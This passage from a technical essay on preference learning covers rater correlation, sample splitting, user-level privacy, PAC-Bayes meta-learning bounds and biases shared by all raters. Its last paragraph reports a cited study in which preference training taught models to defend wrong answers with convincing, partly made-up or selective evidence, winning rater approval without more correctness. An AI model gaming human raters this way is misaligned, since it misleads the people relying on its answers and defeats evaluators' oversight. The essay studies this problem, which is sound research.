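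An analysis that tracks each rater across items needs more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that such tracking raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one data set, DICES.

Some of this variation cancels in comparisons. Each rater has a personal baseline, which statisticians model as a random effect (*Who and What?*, 2026). A generous rater gives higher scores to both responses in a pair, so the baseline doesn't affect which one wins. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrected a reward model's scores for each rater's baseline and scale on PRISM, a public collection of ratings by about 1,500 people in 75 countries. The corrected scores were 8.6% closer to the raters' own, but the share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%. The correlation that matters for a preference bound is therefore probably lower than the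 correlation in raw scores.

People's tastes differ, however. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. The best models scored 70–75% without information about the user, while a judge given the user's criteria scored about 98%. The models do much better than chance because many people want the same things, such as a clear structure.

A developer can't easily fix a panel by balancing its raters' personal characteristics. Raj compared raters' baselines and scales with six such characteristics, including age, education and political orientation. Only the link between gender and the baseline survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful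 for 18.6% of prompts, but that personal characteristics explained little or none of who was inconsistent.

### Splitting, privacy and tasks at the level of people

The remedies for shared labels also work for shared raters if we treat each rater as one example. With sample splitting, the developer assigns raters to two groups before any work begins. Group A writes demonstrations and labels pairs for the reference, and group B labels the evaluation pairs. The prior then does not depend on group B, and the bounds for dependent labels apply to the population that both groups came from.

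Some recent work already splits the data by person. Raj's reward model trained on 1,113 PRISM participants and predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. *LoRe* (2025) reports separate accuracies for new pairs from known users and for new users. But splitting would loosen the bound a lot for a developer with only 40 raters. With 20 raters in group B and a measured error of 25%, the bound of Ralaivola and colleagues rises from 53% to 63%. Recruiting new people for a final test is therefore better if the budget allows it.

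Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change an algorithm's output, and it becomes much more demanding when the examples are raters instead of labels. If the developer tunes the reference on 40,000 labels with $\varepsilon=0.01$ per label, the correction to a bound on the panel risk is only about 5 nats. But replacing a rater who gave 1,000 labels changes 1,000 examples, each of which can multiply a probability by up to $e^{0.01}$, so the guarantee per rater is $\varepsilon=10$. With 40 raters as the examples, the correction could be as large as 400 nats, or 10 per rater, which would make the bound vacuous. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) makes the general point that privacy per record gives the weakest protection to the people who contribute the most records.

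The alternative is to limit each person's total influence during training. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* tests a version of DP-SGD that does this. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines the matching guarantee for preference labels, which covers all of one person's labels but treats the prompts and responses as public. That wouldn't be enough for a reference model tuned on demonstrations, because the text comes from the rater.

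With few raters, strong privacy for each person also hides what the raters have in common. For 40 raters, a correction of about 2 nats requires $\varepsilon\approx0.16$ per person. Suppose the developer only wants to learn what share of the panel prefers formal answers. The standard method adds Laplace noise to the true share, and at this $\varepsilon$ the noise has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With 400 raters and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the standard deviation is 7 points.

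Another approach in PAC-Bayes theory uses the panel's labels to tune the prior. *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013) considers a learner that has seen several related tasks and wants to do well on a new one. If we treat predicting one person's choices as a task, the panel supplies the observed tasks and a future user supplies the new one. The learner starts with a *hyperprior*, a distribution over priors that is fixed before it sees any data. After seeing the panel's labels, it chooses a *hyperposterior*, which favours priors that worked well for the panel. For each new user, it draws a prior from the hyperposterior and trains on a few of that user's labels.

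A reference tuned by the panel can be treated here as part of the hyperposterior. The bound accounts for the tuning through the KL divergence between the hyperposterior and the hyperprior. It also adds one penalty for the limited number of people and another for the limited number of labels from each. With unlimited labels per person, only the first penalty remains, as in the bound of Barreto and colleagues.

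Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, proved a version in which the penalty for a limited number of people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{hyperposterior}\,\|\,\text{hyperprior})+\ln\frac{2J}{\delta}}{2(J-1)}}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and no divergence, the first penalty adds 31 percentage points to the error bound for 40 raters and 11 for 400. If tuning the reference adds 50 nats of divergence, the penalty rises to 86 points for 40 raters and 27 for 400. The second penalty adds at least 8 points with 1,000 labels per rater and at least 27 with 100, because the theorem bounds the error of a separate predictor for each person.

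These numbers are too large to certify a model tuned by a typical panel, but learning a shared starting point and adapting it to each user may still work well. Barreto and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of the text. Their model learned features common to all the raters, then used ten comparisons from a new user to estimate how much that user cared about each feature. It predicted about 70% of new users' choices, and its accuracy rose with the number of raters in training. Fine-tuning only the last layer of an ordinary reward model on the same ten comparisons did no better than using a model that wasn't adapted.

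### A bias that every rater shares

All of these methods deal with differences between people. If everyone in the population overrates long answers, like the raters in the earlier example, new raters will approve of them just as the panel did. The population risk can then be close to zero even though the answers get no better.

The correlation $\rho$ depends on differences between raters, so a bias common to all of them adds nothing to it. If the raters agreed on everything except for random slips, $\rho$ would be zero, and all 40,000 labels from 40 people would count as independent. The bound would then be at its tightest, whether the raters were right or all made the same mistake.

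Several such biases are well documented. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists studies in which people preferred responses that agreed with them and judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. Reward models and automatic judges favour longer answers, and AI judges share several biases with people, so replacing the human raters with models wouldn't necessarily help. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, regards many of these effects as features of human judgment rather than labelling errors, which makes them difficult to remove during data collection.

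Even a small shared bias can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which a fifth of the labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick one kind of response. Among pairs that would otherwise split evenly, this kind wins 53% of the time, however many labels the developer collects. The reward model then scores it 0.12 higher. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of that response by about 3.3. An independent reference doesn't prevent this, because the factor depends only on the reward model and $\beta$.

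*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which preference training taught models to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it made up or selective. Human approval rose, but the answers were correct hardly more often than before. The researchers found the problem by checking whether the answers were right. More ratings from the same people, or from new people fooled in the same way, would not have revealed it.
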